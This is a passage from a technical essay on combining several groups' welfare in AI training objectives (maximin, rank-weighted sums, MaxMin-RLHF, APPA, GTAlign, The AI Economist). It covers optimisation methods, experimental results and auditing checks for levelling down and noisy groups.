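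This resembles the conflict between ex post and ex ante evaluation, with steps in place of possible outcomes. But the case for adding up each person's welfare first is stronger here, because two people who take turns both get the good, while someone who loses a fair lottery had only a chance of it.

Adding up welfare across the steps of an episode is still wrong when later help can't make up for earlier neglect. For example, a patient who needs urgent treatment on Monday may gain nothing from extra attention on Tuesday. In such cases, the developer should use a single welfare score for the whole episode that reflects this.

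To score whole episodes, the system can keep a running total of each person's welfare. The reward for each step is the change in the combined score of these totals. If the users take turns, their totals go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The score goes from 0 to 1 to 3, so the two rewards are 1 and 2, which add up to the final score. Equal shares earn 1.2 at each step, so a system that plans only one step ahead will still choose them. To choose taking turns, it has to plan further ahead. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, also stops the rewards from adding up exactly to the final score.

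Running totals make the problem much larger, because the best action depends on what everyone has received so far. If each person's total can take 11 values, two people have 121 possible combinations and ten people have about 26 billion. A neural network doesn't need to list them all, but it has to learn how to act across them. The operator also has to recognise the same person at every step, which raises privacy problems. Two people who make the same request may get different answers because of their histories.

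The same question arises when a developer trains on many prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues average each group's reward over all prompts before they take the minimum. If one response suits the first group and the next suits the second, as in the plan of taking turns, each group averages 0.5, which beats the 0.4 from equal shares. If the developer instead takes the minimum for each prompt separately, taking turns scores 0 on both prompts and equal shares win. Two developers who both say they maximise the minimum can therefore end up with different systems, depending on whether they average over prompts first.

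### How to optimise a minimum

Training usually follows a slope, changing the model in whatever direction raises the score fastest. The minimum has a kink wherever two groups tie for worst off, so it has no single slope there. The developer can instead use a subgradient, which is the slope for any one of the tied groups or an average of their slopes. In practice, the developer finds the currently worst-off group and gives its reward an extra weight of b for the next update. For a rank-weighted sum, the developer sorts the groups and gives each one the weight for its rank.

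Suppose a system can give response X, which is worth 1 to the first group and 0.2 to the second, or response Y, which is worth 0 and 0.8. Giving each response half the time achieves the highest possible minimum, with both groups getting 0.5 on average. If the system starts by always giving X, the second group is worse off, so training on that group's reward makes Y more common. Once the system gives Y more than half the time, the first group is worse off, and training makes X more common again. The system swings back and forth around the best mixture, and the updates have to shrink for it to settle.

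A smoother method gives every group a weight and adjusts the weights gradually. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes such objectives as a game. One player designs a world, and an adversary then decides which of its inhabitants the designer will be. The adversary always picks the worst-off person, so the designer's best strategy is maximin. Restricting the adversary produces milder objectives:

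- For T + b·min, everybody has a weight of 1 and the adversary can distribute only the additional weight b.
- For a rank-weighted sum, the adversary has a fixed list of weights and decides who gets which. With weights of 2.2, 1 and 0.8, the worst assignment for (7, 12, 17) gives 41, which is the usual score. The reverse assignment gives 55.

During training, the adversary shifts weight towards groups with low rewards while the model learns to raise the weighted sum. In the example with X and Y, the pure minimum reaches its optimum with weights of 3/8 on the first group and 5/8 on the second. Both responses then have a weighted value of 0.5, so the model can't raise the weighted sum by moving away from the even mixture.

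Cousins shows that under mild conditions these games have a shape that suits gradient descent-ascent, a method in which the two players take turns making small improvements. Games that involve large neural networks generally lack that shape, so a developer has no guarantee of reaching the best solution.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) explains why a nonlinear combination of rewards is harder to train on than a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, a developer can add up the weighted rewards and train on the total, but this method fails for nonlinear combinations. The paper defines a target set of outcomes whose combined reward exceeds some constant, and steers the model towards that set. The practical version of this approach requires almost no further training once a developer has a model optimised for each objective.

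### Training for the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF applies the first of these methods but leaves out the total. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the model on that group's reward alone.

In a small test with the language model GPT-2, 80% of the feedback came from a group that preferred positive film reviews and 20% from a group that preferred short ones. A model trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. The max-min version's reviews were both positive and short.

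Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B. GPT-4 played the annotators and also judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original. These are the win rates, in percent, for one of three pairs of groups:

| Training | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of two group rewards | 57.5 | 60.0 | 58.8 |
| One pooled reward, equal groups | 56.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
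| One pooled reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1 | 45.1 | 50.1 |

Maximising the minimum reward did better for both groups, so the second group's gain did not make the first worse off. That suggests much of the benefit came from learning separate rewards, which would also have helped a system that maximised the average of the two. The experiment didn't test such a system, so it can't show how much maximising the minimum contributed. It also used only 50 test prompts, which makes differences of a few points unreliable.

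Separate rewards work less well when one group supplies little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) adds a layer to the reward model that learns from everyone's feedback, and gives each group its own weights on that layer's output. The goal is still to maximise the minimum reward across groups, but the estimates for small groups can draw on preferences they share with others. The table gives the minority's average score in two tasks, continuing film reviews and solving school mathematics problems.

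| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate rewards | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For reviews, a model trained on the minority's true preferences would score 0.808, so an objective devoted entirely to the worst-off group can still serve it badly when the group's preferences have to be inferred. The shared layer helped with reviews whatever the minority's share of the data. In mathematics it helped only up to a 10% share, perhaps because a larger minority has enough data of its own and gains less from a layer that mostly reflects other people. With separate rewards, the minority did worse at 5% than at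 1%, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs.

Mukherjee and colleagues also subtract the same uncertainty penalty from every group's estimated rewards. This matters when the objective includes a minimum over groups, because if each group had its own penalty, the smallest group would usually get the largest one. The system might then treat that group as the worst off only because it had little data on its members.

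Chakraborty's method uses only one group's rewards at each update. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep all the groups in the score and give more weight to those that have done badly so far. They track each group's past rewards with a running average, calculated as 80% of the previous average plus 20% of the latest reward. A group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times its weight. This is a compact form of the running totals described above, since it stores only one number per group. But a reward from ten rounds ago counts only about a tenth as much as a new one. The average also measures how well training is serving each group, not what any user has received.

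The experiments used survey questions and three small language models. The reward measured how closely a model's answers matched those of each country or demographic group. The adaptive weights improved the worst group's match by up to 28% compared with a plain average, and in most cases kept a better overall match than using the minimum did. Of the methods tested on language models here, adaptive weighting comes closest to combining total welfare with priority to the worst-off.

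The formula that combines the rewards has an odd feature, though. For each question it computes

log( average of e^(αᵍ·rᵍ) )

where rᵍ is a group's reward and αᵍ its weight, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. With positive weights, the exponential slightly favours whichever group already has the higher reward. Two groups with weights of 0.5 score 0.261 at (0.2, 0.8) but only 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5). All the protection for lagging groups therefore comes from the changing weights. The formula it adapts, by Park and colleagues, has the same form as Rigobon's, with a single α for everyone, and a strongly negative α gives nearly the minimum.

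The method also returns to a plain average when a fairness index reaches 0.99. The index is 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. If 19 groups are at 0.8 and one is at 0.5, the index is about 0.993, so the system would stop giving the worst-off group extra weight. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested a similar adaptive method and often found an index of 0.99, which it describes as near-perfect fairness. That method's minimum scores were also competitive. Readers need those scores as well as the index, because the index can be high even when one group is badly served.

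### Applying the objective to finished drafts

A developer can also use a social welfare function to choose among responses. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model to draft statements that a group of people with different views might accept. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and a social welfare function used these predictions to rank the drafts. The researchers compared several functions, including the sum and the minimum. Participants preferred the best system's statements to those of a prompt-only language model more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinions written by people more than 65% of the time.

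Each ranking used one function at a time, but the same predictions would also work for a combined objective. Suppose three people's predicted agreement is (6, 6, 2) for one draft and (4, 4, 4) for another. Under T + b·min, the first wins if b is below 1 and the second wins if b is above 1. Changing b takes no new training, so it is convenient to test a weight's effect this way before building it into a model. However, ranking can only choose among existing drafts, so if every draft neglects the same person, no weight will help.

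### Multiplying instead of adding

*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (2025) describes two ways to combine a measure of usefulness with a measure of fairness, adding them with a weight or multiplying them. Multiplying can still involve an implicit weight, even though designers don't seem to choose one.

The best-known example is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). In its simulated economy, agents gather materials, trade and build houses to earn coins, while another agent learns to set their taxes. The tax-setter's score is productivity, measured as the total number of coins, multiplied by equality, measured as one minus the Gini coefficient and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% compared with the best-known alternatives, including a standard formula from tax theory.

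This product is a weighted sum in disguise. The rescaled Gini coefficient is I divided by (N − 1)·T, so

T × (1 − I/((N − 1)·T)) = T − I/(N − 1)

The objective is therefore T − c·I with c = 1/(N − 1), the limit above which levelling down raises the score. An extra coin adds 2 to the score if it goes to the poorest agent and 0 if it goes to the richest. Agents with (10, 20, 30) coins score 40, and the score stays at 40 if the richest loses 10 and nobody gains. A developer who copied the formula from *The AI Economist* to combine total income with equality would also be accepting that the richest person's losses don't matter.

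*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant on the square root of the product of user welfare and model welfare, which is a prioritarian rule for two parties.

The two parties whose welfare is combined are the user and the model. Half of user welfare is the quality of the answer, and the rest depends on the answer's length and on how long the reasoning takes. Model welfare is 40% answer quality and 20% length, and the other 40% measures whether the model reasons in a prescribed format and fills in a table of payoffs correctly. The model's "welfare" therefore consists largely of things the developers want from it. If user welfare falls from 0.9 to 0.65 and model welfare rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.62. A long chain of reasoning in the right format could cause this change and leave the user worse off.

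Zhu and colleagues report that their method raised "social welfare" by 7.2% over its baselines on familiar kinds of tasks and by 10.5% on new ones. That measure is the same square root the model trained on, so the gain mostly shows that training worked. A user study gives better evidence, since satisfaction ratings rose by 11.3%. The method seems useful for balancing answer quality against cost, but the experiments don't test whether a system can share benefits fairly among people.

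### How language models divide benefits by themselves

A developer might hope to skip all this and ask a capable language model to share things out fairly. The best available test gives little support to that idea. Shi and colleagues, whose 20 models distributed tasks less equally than random assignment did, also gave each model an overall score by multiplying fairness by the return on the work:

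| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next task to whoever has had fewest | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Next task to those with the best returns | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Best language model (DeepSeek-V3-0324) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Lowest-scoring language model (GPT-5-High) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random assignment, and two simple rules beat all 20. Models that people rated highly in ordinary conversation did no better, and several came near the bottom. However, the overall score favors return. Shi and colleagues made the score a product so that neither goal could succeed at the other's complete expense, but return has no upper limit, so the second rule came second despite a very unequal distribution. The models also saw only the last three rounds of history, which may have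 made it harder to keep the distribution even over about a hundred rounds.

The models' priorities were easy to change. Limits on the length of their output made them give more weight to efficiency, while threats or temptations in the prompt made them distribute tasks more equally but somewhat less efficiently.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models divide goods, their solutions don't consistently follow any of the standard definitions of fairness it tested, and often differ from what people prefer. Explaining why people's preferred allocations were fair had no consistent effect.

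Both tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. But an operator can't infer a model's distributive priorities from its general ability, and has to test those priorities with the prompts and limits the system will have when deployed.

### Auditing the result

An audit needs a fixed set of test cases and an estimate of every person's or group's welfare under each option. The auditor then changes one weight at a time and records where the choice switches. For the running example of A (10, 10, 10), B (2, 20, 20) and C (7, 12, 17), with c = 0.1:

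| Value of b | Choice | Total | Lowest | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.88 | B | 42 | 2 | 36 |
| 0.88 to 1.33 | C | 36 | 7 | 20 |
| above 1.33 | A | 30 | 10 | 0 |

A developer who chose b = 1 can see that a slightly smaller weight would have left someone at 2 instead of 7. If stakeholders would accept any weight from 0.8 to 1.2, they haven't yet settled the choice between B and C.

The sweep also provides a test of whether training worked. If the options and c stay the same, raising b can never lower the minimum of the chosen option. If the system switches to a different option when b rises, only the weight on the minimum has changed, so the new option must have a higher minimum. By the same reasoning, raising c alone can never increase inequality. If a trained system breaks either pattern by more than sampling error, training has failed to find the best policy for at least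 one of the weights.

Training failures are common enough to look for. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting point, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. Since retraining is expensive, an auditor can first rescore stored responses under many weightings of the objective, then retrain several times at a few weightings close to those where the top-scoring response changes.

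To test for levelling down, the auditor gives the system pairs of options in which one is worse for somebody and better for nobody, such as (5, 5, 9) and (5, 5, 5). The system should never choose the worse one. Checking that c is below the limit isn't enough, because a trained model can depart from its formula, and the number of people affected may be larger in use than in training. The auditor should also compare each group's welfare before and after training. If one group has lost and no other has gained, the training has caused levelling down, even if measured inequality has fallen.

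The last check is whether the choice depends on one noisy group. At b = 1 and c = 0.1, C beats B by 41 to 40.4. Each unit of the worst-off person's welfare adds 2.2 to the score, so an error of about 0.27 units (0.6/2.2) in that person's level is enough to reverse the choice. For the best-off person, the error would have to be 0.75 units. If estimates are typically off by a whole unit, the system can't rank B and C reliably, whatever its weights.

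When the objective compares groups, the auditor can refit each reward model on random samples of its annotators and count how often the choice changes or a different group becomes worst off. The auditor can also lower one group's reported rewards slightly and measure how much that group gains. Under weights like APPA's, a group that understates its satisfaction by 0.1 could almost triple its weight relative to an equally well-served group, so people who understand the system have a reason to complain more.

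If the choice depends on a group with few annotators, the best remedy is usually to collect more feedback from that group. Lowering b would also make the system more stable, but it would disadvantage the people who are really worst off.
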